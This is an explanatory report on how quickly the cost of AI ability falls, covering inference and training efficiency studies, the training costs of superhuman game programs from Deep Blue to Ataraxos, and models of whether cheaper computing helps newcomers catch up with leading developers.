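Two studies from late 2026 reach different conclusions. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published in September, Epoch AI's David Roodman and Lynette Bye estimate that the cost falls by a factor of 13 each year. The underlying research measures the cost of completing tasks since 2023 and accounts for users' ability to vary how long the same model reasons.

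Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimates that the price of a given level of ability fell by only about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, or by a factor of 1.7 each year. The 95% confidence interval runs from 10% to 59%. Zhu combined thousands of test scores into one measure of ability for each model, then estimated how the advertised price per token changed for models of equal ability. All of the fall took place in 2025, with no clear change from January to July 2026.

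Much of the difference arises because Zhu's price index covers the whole market, including expensive models that a careful buyer would avoid. But Zhu also looked at the cheapest models above a fixed level of ability, and their prices fell by only 37% to 57% a year, depending on the level. Those levels were set by the models on sale in January 2025 and had become fairly undemanding by 2026, so the result fits the slow decline that Gundlach and colleagues found for their lowest band.

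Zhu's estimate is also sensitive to the choice of tests. Six of the ten tests that anchor the ability scale showed signs that some models had seen the questions in training. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it changed how far apart they were on the scale. In one version of the calculation, this cut the estimated annual price fall from 59% to 32%. Other studies that rely on public tests may have the same problem.

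Zhu found no clear fall in the cost of a completed task, but this is weak evidence against Epoch AI's figure of 13 because the token counts came from a single round of measurements in summer 2026, which Zhu applied to every earlier month. The counts also covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's data.

A reasonable estimate is that the cost of abilities that were fairly new in 2024 and 2025 fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. That is too high for older abilities, and there isn't enough evidence to say whether it held in 2026. If the cost falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, a $100 task will cost $1 within two or three years, compared with nine years if it falls by 40% a year.

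In Zhu's data, customers who stayed with the same model got very little of the savings. A typical model's own price fell by only 7% a year, and half of the total improvement came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data.

### The best models cost more to run

While old abilities became cheaper, the cost of running the highest-scoring model of the day rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, according to Gundlach and colleagues. The new top models were often larger and wrote much more before answering. In one extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at full effort on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

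The direction of this trend is more certain than its speed because very few models set records. The estimate uses seven data points for GPQA Diamond and five for each of the other two tests.

Gundlach and colleagues also looked at how much progress a fixed budget would have bought. Among the best-value models, the logit of the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, rose by 1.30 a year. With the cost of the test held constant, it rose by 0.68 a year, so about half of the progress accompanied higher spending. On the AIME competition mathematics problems, the figures were 2.6 and 2.2. An amateur with a fixed budget would therefore have seen progress much slower than the overall rate in science questions, but only slightly slower in competition mathematics.

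People disagree about whether high running costs will last. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that recent training methods improve models mainly by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs. Developers can spread the cost of training over all their customers, but someone has to pay for the extra output every time. In its February 2026 article, Epoch AI accepts much of this but replies that Ord looked only at models that were the best available at release. A task that costs $50,000 when AI first manages it would cost $500 two years later if costs fell tenfold each year, or $2,000 if they fell fivefold.

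The two positions are compatible because users who always want the newest ability will keep paying high prices, while those who can wait will pay much less for the same work. Epoch AI sees limits to the savings, however. Very small models may never handle long, varied tasks well, and heavily distilled models tend to be less reliable than users would expect from their test scores.

### The cost of training a model of fixed ability

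Training has become more efficient too. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, estimate that reaching a given level of ability takes about six times less training compute each year. They combined results from around 40 tests into a single ability score for each of about 200 models, and related it to training compute like this:

C = k × ln(F) + b

As training methods improve, developers need less compute, measured in operations, to train a model to the same ability score. If b is the quality of the training methods and k is how much ability extra compute adds, then a rise of Δb in a year cuts the compute needed by a factor of e^(Δb ÷ k). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates k at 0.168 and the yearly rise in b among leading models at 0.297, which gives a factor of e^1.77, or about 6.

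The value of k is the weak point because it comes from just 12 models, four from each of three generations of Meta's Llama family. The first two generations imply that the compute needed falls by factors of 5 and 4 a year, and the third implies a factor of 20. Including statistical uncertainty, the range is 1 to 50. The equation also assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute in small training runs as in large ones, which may not be true.

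Training Olmo 3, the model from the first section, cost $2.75 million. If GPU prices stayed the same, a sixfold saving would let another team train an equally capable model a year later for about $460,000. At the ends of the range, the cost would be $2.75 million or about $55,000.

Teams that are catching up may save more than the sixfold estimate suggests. They know the goal is achievable, they can copy published methods, and they can train on a stronger model's output, which is called distillation. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main calculation to isolate the effect of compute in the final training run, but a newcomer who only wants a working model has no reason to avoid distillation.

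Two other calculations by Ho and colleagues give this argument some support. When they followed the models with the most efficient training methods at each date, instead of the most capable models, the saving rose to about 9 times a year, with a range of 3 to 40. In an appendix, they directly compared the smallest training runs that had reached each level of ability over time. The median saving was about 10 times a year, but individual results ranged from 2 to 400, and they considered this method less reliable than their main one.

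Some of the apparent catching up may be misleading. Newer developers have had more chance to prepare their models for well-known tests, so an equal score may not mean equal ability. Many newer models also do more reasoning when they answer, which moves part of the cost from training to use, as in the MIRI example from the first section. That may be a better trade for an amateur who plans to ask a few hundred questions than for someone who plans to ask millions.

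## What did superhuman game players cost, and what do they cost now?

Training a program to beat the best humans at a complex game could cost millions of dollars in the late 2010s. By 2025, a university team could do it for less than $8,000. Running such programs has also become cheaper. Some older ones needed a supercomputer or hundreds of chips to play, but their successors run on a desktop computer or one rented GPU. Most of the savings came from better methods, and cheaper hardware contributed less.

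Games give the clearest record of these costs because their rules rarely change and programs from different years can often play each other. The costs are harder to determine. Some developers publish what they spent, but for other systems, outsiders have estimated how much hardware the developer used and multiplied it by a public rental price.

### Chess: Deep Blue on a desktop

Early computer chess champions depended on extraordinary hardware. Friedel (2026), in *How much faster are computers today?*, recalls that the program Cray Blitz won two consecutive world computer chess championships on a Cray-1, a supercomputer that cost $8 million. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using 30 processors and 480 chips that IBM designed only for chess. Deep Blue had no training run in the modern sense, so the money went to its engineers and the machine itself.

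Deep Blue examined 200 million chess positions a second, according to *Chess*, a post on the programming blog Coding Horror. The blogger's PC, with an Intel Core 2 Duo processor, examined 4.45 million. The post concludes that the fastest desktops were more than 15 years behind Deep Blue, but this comparison leaves out software.

*Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, tested how much difference software makes. A hardware overhang exists when computers are already fast enough for some ability but nobody has written the software yet. The author took Stockfish 8, a version of the chess engine from before it used neural networks, and looked for the slowest computer on which it could still play at Kasparov's rating of about 2,850.

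The author simulated older computers by limiting how many positions Stockfish could examine in each game, which has much the same effect as using a slower processor with the same thinking time. About 10,000 matches against older engines and slowed-down copies of Stockfish gave a rating for each limit. The author then used old speed tests to convert the limits into MIPS (millions of processor instructions per second), and matched each speed to the year when a processor that fast went on sale.

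Stockfish's rating fell from about 3,400 at 2019 speeds to 2,850 at 68 million instructions per second (MIPS). A 100 MHz Intel 486, a desktop chip from 1994, managed 70 MIPS. With modern software, an ordinary desktop could have played at Kasparov's level three years before Deep Blue did. By one estimate, better software was equivalent to at most slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computation. The advantage shrank on the slowest machines, and neural-network engines ran less well on old hardware. Leela Chess Zero needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000.

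The author puts the error in the speed estimates at perhaps 20%, and certainly below 50%. The rating scale is a bigger worry because it combines ratings of programs with ratings of humans. By the post's figures, Stockfish needed 68 MIPS to reach a rating of 2,850 but a few thousand to reach 3,000, so an error of 150 points could move the date by several years. The simulated 486 also had more memory than most real ones, but this matters less because, according to the same author's follow-up, memory changes Stockfish's rating by only a few points.

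That follow-up, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), compares Stockfish 3 from 2013 with Stockfish 13 from 2021. Good desktop processors became about 8 times faster over those years, but Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much computation to match Stockfish 13. With 8 times as much computation, Stockfish 3 gained 189 points. The gap between the two versions was 379 points on one rating list and 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests. The follow-up therefore attributes 30% to 50% of the progress to hardware and the rest to software.

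Software's share is probably larger than that. Both gaps appear to come from games in which the two versions ran on equally fast computers, so they measure only the improvement in software. The 189 points from faster chips should then be added to each gap, which raises software's share to 67% or 77%. However, all the test games lasted 30 seconds or less, and the split may differ in longer games.

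### Go: the $35 million estimate

Go was the next challenge, and at first it needed even more hardware. AlphaGo, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, according to Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019). MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017) notes that AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games, played on just four TPUs, Google's own AI chips.

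Training AlphaGo Zero was another matter. The best-known estimate comes from a blog post, *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018), which uses this calculation:

training cost = games × moves per game × hours per move × TPUs per machine × price per TPU-hour

In its first training run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days and spent about 0.4 seconds on each move. The post assumes 211 moves per game and four TPUs per machine, which gives about 460,000 TPU-hours. At Google's rental price of $6.50 an hour, they would cost $3.0 million. A second run lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games. Its neural network had twice as many layers, so the post doubles the time per move and estimates the cost at $35.4 million.

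The $35 million is therefore for the strongest version. AlphaGo Zero was already better than the program that had beaten Lee after 36 hours of the first run. By the same calculation, reaching that level cost about $1.5 million.

The number of TPUs is the weakest part of the estimate. At four per machine, DeepMind would have used about 6,380 at once in the first run. Modern Descartes' *AlphaGo Zero*, another blog analysis, puts the number at about 2,000 and reports that Aja Huang, a member of the AlphaGo team, confirmed it. With 2,000 TPUs, the three-day run would cost about $940,000, and the 40-day run would cost about $11 million if the same correction applies.

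AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends* reaches a similar figure of about $10 million, which includes experiments before the final run. It also quotes a report that DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero on hardware that cost as much as $35 million. That figure matches the blog post's only by coincidence, because it is the price of buying equipment that DeepMind also used for other projects. Dodge (2021), in *Position*, points out that DeepMind's own costs would have been lower than rental prices suggest. An outsider might have paid between $11 million and $35 million to repeat the 40-day run.

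### How KataGo cut the cost

Facebook's researchers built ELF OpenGo, their own version of DeepMind's method. Training it took about 2,000 V100s (an Nvidia data-centre GPU from 2017) for nearly two weeks, or 74 GPU-years. David Wu, at the trading firm Jane Street, later developed KataGo, which surpassed ELF after 19 days on about 27 V100s, or 1.4 GPU-years. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes this as a 50-fold reduction in computation. Both programs trained on V100s, so none of the reduction came from better chips. In three 400-game matches on a single V100, KataGo scored between 60% and 64% against ELF.

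Wu tested what made the difference by training versions of KataGo for about two days, each with one technique missing, and estimating how much longer they took to reach the same strength:

| Technique | What it does | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership and score predictions | The network predicts who will control each point on the board, and the final score | 1.65 |
| Global pooling | The network combines information from the whole board | 1.60 |
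| Go-specific information | The program supplies useful facts, such as which stones an opponent can trap | 1.55 |
| Varying the search | KataGo thinks hard on only some moves, so it finishes more games | 1.37 |
| Predicting the reply | The network also learns to guess the opponent's next move | 1.30 |
| Forced exploration | KataGo tries unlikely moves but doesn't learn to repeat the bad ones | 1.25 |

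The ownership prediction saves computation by giving the network more feedback from each game. A network that learns only from wins and losses gets one result from a game of some 200 moves, and that result doesn't identify the mistakes. If it also learns who controlled each point at the end, the feedback shows which parts of the board it misjudged, so it needs fewer games.

Multiplying the six speed-ups gives a factor of about 9. Four of the techniques could work in other games and account for a factor of 3.6, while the ownership predictions and the Go-specific information account for a factor of 2.6. That leaves a factor of more than 5 unexplained. Wu thinks that several techniques help more in longer training runs and that differences in engineering explain some of the rest. KataGo also started with a small network, which needed less compute, and switched to larger ones as it improved.

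Wu gives the GPU time but no price. The run took 27 × 19 × 24 = 12,312 GPU-hours. In November 2026, Sarı's median rental price for chips released before 2020, which include the V100, was $1.06 an hour. At that price, the run would cost about $13,000, compared with about $690,000 for ELF's.

A newer chip might reduce the bill further. By Nvidia's specifications, an H100 can do about eight times as many 16-bit operations per second as a V100, but it costs only 2.6 times as much to rent at October's price of $2.74 an hour for completed H100 rentals. The same training would cost a little over $4,000 on H100s if they were used as fully as the V100s, although KataGo's small network might make that difficult.

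*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that KataGo's later and strongest networks took over 15,000 GPU-days to train, measured in V100s. That is 29 times as much as the first run and would cost at least $380,000 at the November price. Human players have still learned to exploit weaknesses in these networks.

KataGo's $13,000 cost is hard to compare with the millions for AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind released neither AlphaGo Zero's code nor its trained model, so nobody outside the company could arrange a match between the two programs. The comparison with ELF is much more reliable.

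### Poker for $144

Poker adds hidden information, so a program has to consider every hand its opponents might hold. Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, beat leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017. It used around 15 million core-hours (one core-hour is one processor core used for an hour) over two months to develop its strategy, according to the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *Life Isn’t Chess*. It used 1,400 cores to play, according to Carnegie Mellon University.

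Two years later, Pluribus beat professionals at the six-player game after training for 12,400 core-hours, about 1/1,200 of what Libratus used. The training took eight days on one 64-core server. Brown and Sandholm, who built both programs, put the cost at about $144 at the spot prices of the time. "I don't think anybody thought it would be that cheap," Brown told the Pittsburgh centre. At the same price per core-hour, Libratus would have cost about $174,000. Pluribus needed only two CPUs to play.

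During training, Pluribus built a rough strategy for the whole game by playing against copies of itself and calculating how much better or worse each alternative choice would have been. It treated similar hands as identical, considered no more than 14 bet sizes at a time, and usually skipped choices that had done very badly.

A rough strategy was enough because Pluribus refined it during play by looking ahead from its current position. Libratus could look ahead only near the end of a hand, when it could calculate every possible finish. Pluribus could stop its search before the end of the hand because it allowed for each player to choose among four ways of playing the rest. The search took between 1 and 33 seconds on two CPUs, so a modest amount of computation during play replaced a great deal of training.

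The main test lasted 10,000 hands, each with five professionals at the table. Pluribus won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand (the big blind is the larger of two compulsory opening bets), with a standard error of 25 thousandths. If Pluribus were only as good as the professionals, it would do this well by luck about 3% of the time. In a second test, five copies of Pluribus played against one professional at a time, without cooperating, and again came out ahead. This is good evidence that Pluribus was better than the professionals, but how much better is much less certain.

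### Stratego for less than $8,000

Stratego has far more hidden information than poker. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and a piece's rank stays hidden until it meets an enemy piece. DeepMind's DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on a website in 2022, but lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met at the 2023 world championship.

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a much stronger program, Ataraxos. It beat the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him.

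Training Ataraxos took 16 H100s for a week, plus 4 H100s for four days to train a second network that predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. The team priced the total of 3,072 GPU-hours at less than $8,000. During the match, Ataraxos used about 1.26 seconds of H100 time per move. At $2.74 an hour, a thousand moves would cost about a dollar.

The cost of DeepNash is an outside estimate by the same team, based on DeepMind's report that it used 1,024 TPU nodes and one DeepNash developer's recollection that training lasted two to three months. At 2025 rental prices, that comes to between $3 million and $4.5 million. Sokota and colleagues estimate that their main training run cost about one five-hundredth as much. They offered to arrange a match between the two programs, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

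Part of the saving came from learning more from each game. Ataraxos played about 30 times fewer training games than DeepNash, so the remaining factor of about 17 came from spending less on each one. The team wrote a simulator that runs on GPUs and is designed to simulate about 10 million moves a second. They also trained only on moves that seemed much better or worse than expected, which made each round of training about 2.5 times faster and helped Ataraxos learn more from the same number of games.

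The main new idea in Ataraxos was how it adjusted its learning speed. A program that plays itself in a game with hidden information can keep cycling through the same strategies, like a rock-paper-scissors player who always switches to whatever would have won the last round. Ataraxos began with large changes to its strategy and a strong push towards varied, unpredictable moves, then reduced both together, which kept its progress steady.

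Hardware prices have since risen, so repeating the run would cost more. The same 3,072 GPU-hours would cost about $8,400 at the October 2026 price for completed H100 rentals, or about $12,000 at Sarı's median advertised price of $3.92 per GPU-hour.

### A superhuman player from a master's thesis

The cheapest recent case is a program for Generals.io, a lesser-known online strategy game in which players build armies and search for the enemy's base on a partly hidden map. Straka, Lisý and Schmid spent seven days training the program on four GPUs (*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). It ranked first in ten weekly standings in a row and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The training took 672 GPU-hours, which would cost about $1,800 at the H100 price of $2.74 an hour. The project began as a master's thesis, according to Straka's walkthrough,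 *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*.

"Superhuman" means less in Generals.io than in chess or Go, because the game has only several thousand active players and the best of them have faced much less competition. The game is also easy to simulate. The team's simulator can process over 40 million turns a second on one GPU, about 4,900 times as many as the previous simulator on a 64-thread CPU machine. This kind of training is cheap only when a computer can simulate the task quickly and accurately, which is rarely possible for work such as writing or medicine.

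### The costs side by side

| System | Year | Training cost | Hardware to play | Source of the cost estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | 1997 | No training run | 30 processors and 480 chess chips | – |
| Stockfish 8 | 2016 | No training run | 1994 desktop chip, for Kasparov's level | – |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | 2017 | $11–35 million | 4 TPUs | Outside estimates at 2018 rental prices |
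| Libratus | 2017 | About $174,000 | 1,400 processor cores | Reported core-hours at Pluribus's 2019 price |
| KataGo, first main run | 2019 | About $13,000 | 1 V100 | Wu's GPU-hours at a 2026 price |
| Pluribus | 2019 | About $144 | 2 CPUs | Its developers, at 2019 spot prices |
| DeepNash | 2022 | $3–4.5 million | – | Sokota and colleagues, at 2025 rental prices |
| Ataraxos | 2025 | Less than $8,000 | 1 H100 | Its developers, at 2025 rental prices |
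| Generals.io program | 2026 | About $1,800 | – | Straka and colleagues' GPU-hours at a 2026 H100 price |

The prices come from different years, and the games differ in difficulty, so the most useful comparisons are between programs for the same game. Even these comparisons sometimes understate progress. Pluribus cost far less than Libratus and played against more opponents, and Ataraxos beat a champion who had also beaten DeepNash.

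### Why repeating a result costs less than discovering it

Nearly all of these figures cover only the final training run. This is normal in cost estimates, including those for 124 AI systems in Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023). But a team doing something for the first time also pays to test ideas that fail.

Suppose a team's final run costs $8,000 and follows five full-length runs that failed and 40 short tests at a tenth of the price each. The discovery then cost $80,000 in computing, but anyone who copies the final run pays only $8,000. These numbers are invented, but experiments also added up quickly for KataGo. Wu describes ten test versions that each trained for about two days. Together they took about as long as the main run, and they only measured techniques he already knew would work.

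Salaries can add much more to the cost. DeepNash took dozens of researchers several years. Even for a small team, a few months' pay would exceed the $8,000 that Ataraxos cost to train. An amateur may do this work unpaid, but it still takes time.

When a first attempt goes badly, it is hard to tell whether the idea is wrong, the program has a bug or the training needs to run longer. People who copy earlier work can tell more easily, because they can use published settings and test their programs against finished ones. KataGo, for example, had ELF and the networks of Leela Zero, a volunteer project, as opponents.

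Repeating a result can still be expensive if its discoverers leave out important details. Tian complains in *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF* that DeepMind's papers omitted such details and didn't show which parts of the method mattered. Facebook's team therefore had to work these things out itself, playing 4.9 million training games that would have taken one GPU 15.5 years. Wu published code and measurements for KataGo, so the next team could start from a much cheaper method.

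The same thing happened with the newer games. Like the Ataraxos team, Straka and colleagues trained only on the most informative moves, and halved the cost of each round. Brown and Sandholm, however, published an outline of Pluribus but withheld its code because people play poker for money.

AI may also widen the gap in difficulty between discovering a result and reproducing it. According to a Dwarkesh Podcast discussion of Eric Jang's AlphaGo project, language models were already fairly good at writing and running experiments and adjusting settings, but had more trouble choosing what to investigate next and getting out of dead ends. A person repeating a published result seldom has to do either of those harder tasks.

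Chess also depended on earlier work. Stockfish 8 could have run on a 486 computer from 1994, but nobody could have built it then. Its developers improved it by playing new versions against old ones on far faster computers.

People who only want to use a superhuman program don't need to train one. Wu put KataGo's trained networks online for anyone to download, so a Go player needs only a suitable computer or a GPU rented for about a dollar an hour.

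## Does cheaper computing help newcomers or leaders more?

Cheaper computing lets newcomers reach abilities that leaders already have, but it doesn't usually let them catch up, because leaders also get more computing for their money and their budgets have been growing several-fold a year. Newcomers gain most on tasks where extra performance soon stops being useful, such as reading handwritten digits, while leaders gain most where the reward goes to whoever is slightly better.

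### From money to performance

Pilz and colleagues break the path from money to performance into two steps. A developer spends i dollars on training. Hardware price-performance, f_h, converts the money into a number of operations, b. Algorithmic efficiency, f_a, then converts the operations into performance, p:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

Performance here means something directly measurable, such as how accurately a model predicts text. Both functions improve over time.

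This produces both effects from the first section. The same i now yields a higher p (the performance effect), and reaching a given p takes less i (the access effect). For example, training a program to label photographs with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. By 2021, someone with $5 could train that program, and someone with $1,000 could train a better one.

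The pair of effects comes from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), a paper about data. Tucker and colleagues asked whether AI that learns from fewer examples would weaken companies with huge datasets, and found that those companies might gain more from the improvement than their smaller rivals. Pilz and colleagues applied the same reasoning to computing.

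### How long a newcomer waits

Suppose a leader spends B dollars to train the first model with some ability, and the cost of that ability then falls by a factor of k each year. A newcomer with 1/R of the leader's budget has to wait t years, until the cost has fallen to B ÷ R:

B ÷ k^t = B ÷ R

t = ln(R) ÷ ln(k)

The table shows the wait in years. The first two rates are the ends of the third section's range for fairly new abilities, and the last is Zhu's estimate, the slowest recent one.

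| Leader's budget ÷ newcomer's budget (R) | k = 10 | k = 5 | k = 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 8.7 |
| 10,000 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 17.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.0 | 8.6 | 26.0 |

The wait grows slowly as the gap between a buyer's budget and the original cost widens. If the cost falls tenfold each year (k = 10), a company with $1 million waits two years for an ability that first cost $100 million. An individual with $10,000, a hundredth of the company's budget, waits four years.

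The rates in the table come from studies of what it costs to run models. A better estimate of k for training a model combines the sixfold yearly saving in training compute with Epoch AI's 49% yearly improvement in chips. This makes k about 9 and the wait 4.2 years when R is 10,000. But the estimate of the yearly saving in training compute ranged from a factor of 1 to 50, so the wait could be from 2 to 23 years.

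The formula also assumes that costs keep falling at the same rate, but they fell much more slowly for older, less demanding abilities (see the third section). If an ability gets cheaper quickly at first and slowly later, people with the smallest budgets will wait longer than the table implies.

### Why the leader stays ahead

By the time the individual with $10,000 reaches the old ability, the leader has moved on. After four years at k = 10, the leader's $100 million does what $1 trillion would have done at the start. A useful measure of this is effective computing, which is a developer's budget multiplied by the efficiency with which money becomes performance. If efficiency improves by a factor of E for everyone, the ratio between the leader and the newcomer is:

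(leader's budget × E) ÷ (newcomer's budget × E) = R

The E cancels out, so the leader still has 10,000 times as much effective computing as the newcomer, however large the improvement.

This result depends on the improvement acting as a multiplier. Tucker and colleagues also considered improvements that act more like the same amount of extra data for everyone, such as transfer learning, in which a system trained on one task gets a head start on another. The computing equivalent would be a free block of finished work. If a newcomer has 1 unit of computing and a leader has 10,000, giving each another 100 units cuts the leader's advantage from 10,000 times to about 100 times. Free work of this kind helps newcomers far more than cheaper chips do.

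Efficiency gains can also create temporary monopolies. Some products are worthless below a certain standard, and Tucker and colleagues give self-driving cars as an example. If an efficiency gain lets only the richest developers reach that standard, they face no competition until costs fall further.

The same improvement in performance can be worth more to a large company than to a small one. If better AI makes every company's customers spend 5% more time with its product, a company with a billion customers gains a thousand times as much as one with a million. Amateurs often lack the customers, data or existing product they would need to profit from the improvement.

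### When the gap stops mattering

Even if leaders always have the same multiple of newcomers' effective computing, the difference in usefulness can shrink. For example, programs could already identify handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, which left little for extra computing to improve. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. Leaders who have reached it gain almost nothing from further efficiency improvements, while newcomers keep getting closer to it.

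Some ceilings are practical, meaning that better performance is possible but not useful. For example, a voice-controlled device that needs to recognise only 20 commands doesn't become more useful when its software can also recognise rare words. For a task like this, an amateur needs only enough performance to do the job, which the access effect eventually provides.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, go further and argue that newcomers can nearly catch up even if leaders keep raising their budgets. They measured performance by loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Loss falls more and more slowly as compute increases, and can never fall below a certain minimum. They imagined two developers who start with $1,000 each. One never spends more, while the other spends 3.57 times as much each year. The gap between their losses after t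 years is:

gap = A × (s^t × C)^(−α) − A × (s^t × g^t × C)^(−α)

C is the compute that $1,000 buys at the start, s is the yearly improvement in efficiency that both developers share (a factor of 3.92), and g is the yearly growth in the leader's budget. A and α describe how loss responds to compute, and α is 0.155. With these numbers, the gap peaks after just over three years and then shrinks. After ten years, the leader spends about 336,000 times as much as the newcomer, but the gap is only 44% of its peak.

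The result is less encouraging for amateurs than it first appears. It covers models that learn to imitate a fixed body of human text, which contains only so much to learn. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether it holds for models that learn by trial and error or from text they generate themselves, methods that leading developers now rely on heavily. The paper's evidence was also mixed. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens came closer to the best models, but the gap for models of a fixed size seemed to stay the same or grow.

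A small gap in loss or test scores can also mean a large practical difference. Tucker and colleagues give the example of a system that performs a task correctly with probability p. The average number of successes before its first mistake is p ÷ (1 − p), which is 99 at 99% accuracy and 999 at 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point therefore lets the system complete about ten times as many tasks, on average, before it makes a mistake.

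Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, develop this point. They derive an approximate rule that a model's error rate on a task falls in proportion to its loss, so halving the errors takes about 90 times as much training compute. By the same rule, a leader with 10,000 times as much effective computing makes about a quarter as many errors. Here is an invented example of what happens as both improve:

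| | Newcomer's accuracy | Leader's accuracy | Newcomer's successes before an error | Leader's successes before an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 96% | 99% | 24 | 99 |
| Later | 99.6% | 99.9% | 249 | 999 |

Although the difference in accuracy shrinks from 3 percentage points to 0.3, the leader's system still completes about four times as many tasks as the newcomer's before it fails. The remaining difference matters little to someone who checks each answer, but a lot to someone who wants a program to work alone through hundreds of steps.

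Fogelson and colleagues show that newcomers eventually catch up on any measure with an upper limit, even if the leader's budget keeps growing exponentially. On measures without a limit, they catch up only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Few practical measures grow that slowly. Catching up can also take a long time, because the gap usually widens before it narrows.

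### Contests and winner-takes-all markets

In a zero-sum contest, one side's gain is the other side's loss, so absolute performance matters less than outperforming the opponent. Pilz and colleagues give the examples of share trading, lawsuits, and entertainment companies competing for a fixed amount of attention. A better legal assistant doesn't help someone win a case if the other side has an even better one.

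Games make the difference easy to calculate. Researchers have found that in several board games, a program's Elo rating rises by about the same amount each time its training compute is multiplied by ten. Suppose that amount is 100 points. A leader with 10,000 times as much effective computing as a newcomer is 400 points ahead and, by the formula in the first section, scores about 0.91 per game against the newcomer. A tenfold improvement in efficiency adds 100 points to both ratings, so the expected score stays at 0.91, but both programs may have become unbeatable for humans. As Fogelson and colleagues point out, a cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so expensive hardware no longer brings much advantage in games against humans.

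The leader's advantage can also shrink in contests between machines. Gundlach and colleagues note that extra computing may stop helping as players approach perfect play. In trading, the advantage can shrink for a different reason. In the theoretical model in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (2026), extra computing is valuable to an investor only if it reveals something that prices don't already show. Once many traders use advanced AI, prices reflect much of what it can discover. In one example, calculated from the model and not measured in real markets, an upgrade is worth 0.0233 units while advanced AI is rare among traders, but only 0.0102 once it is common.

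Winner-takes-all markets also favour leaders. In these markets, the best product takes nearly all the sales, and a tiny advantage can be enough, for example when a government gives a whole contract to whichever model performs best. Improving every product equally doesn't change which one is best, so Tucker and colleagues expect better efficiency to have no effect on a pure market of this kind.

Leaders can even keep such a market after they lose their technical advantage. Pilz and colleagues describe how the first company in a market can build its AI into products people already use, which makes switching inconvenient. It can also use early profits to lower its costs. A newcomer that matches the leader's model may therefore still find few customers.

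### Leaders' budgets keep growing

Most of the examples so far have kept the leader's budget fixed, but it has grown quickly for a decade. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) studied 41 models, each among the ten with the most training compute when it came out. They found that the cost of the final training run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. They projected that, at that pace, the largest run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

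The most expensive model in the study was OpenAI's GPT-4, at $40 million, including electricity and the value the hardware lost during training. Buying the hardware would have cost about $800 million. Renting spares a newcomer that initial expense, but not the other costs of development. For the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined most closely, research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the total development cost. They estimated that experiments and failed attempts bring a project's total compute to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final training run.

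If the leader's spending grows by a factor of g each year, the newcomer's wait for the best model, measured from its release, lengthens by ln(g) ÷ ln(k) years each year. With g = 2.4, k = 10 and a starting ratio of 10,000, a newcomer on a fixed budget waits 4 years for today's best model, 4.4 years for next year's, and 5.9 years for the best model released five years from now. The newcomer keeps improving, but at about 72% of the leader's speed.

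More recent figures cover companies' total spending on computing. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch AI's Josh You, puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion between July and September 2026. That is a rate of close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. OpenAI's spending is tripling each year, according to the same piece. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

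These totals include the cost of serving customers, so they aren't comparable with the cost of a training run. Dividing $40 billion by an amateur's $10,000 and putting the result into the waiting-time formula would therefore be wrong. But the totals show how much computing a leader can redirect towards training or running its own models at full effort.

Revenue has grown fast enough to support much of this. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of 2026 and late August. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (2026), the chip analyst Dylan Patel expects the two companies to outbid everyone else for computing because they earn more from it. The leaders' success can therefore raise the price of the hardware amateurs rent,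 as it did in early 2026.

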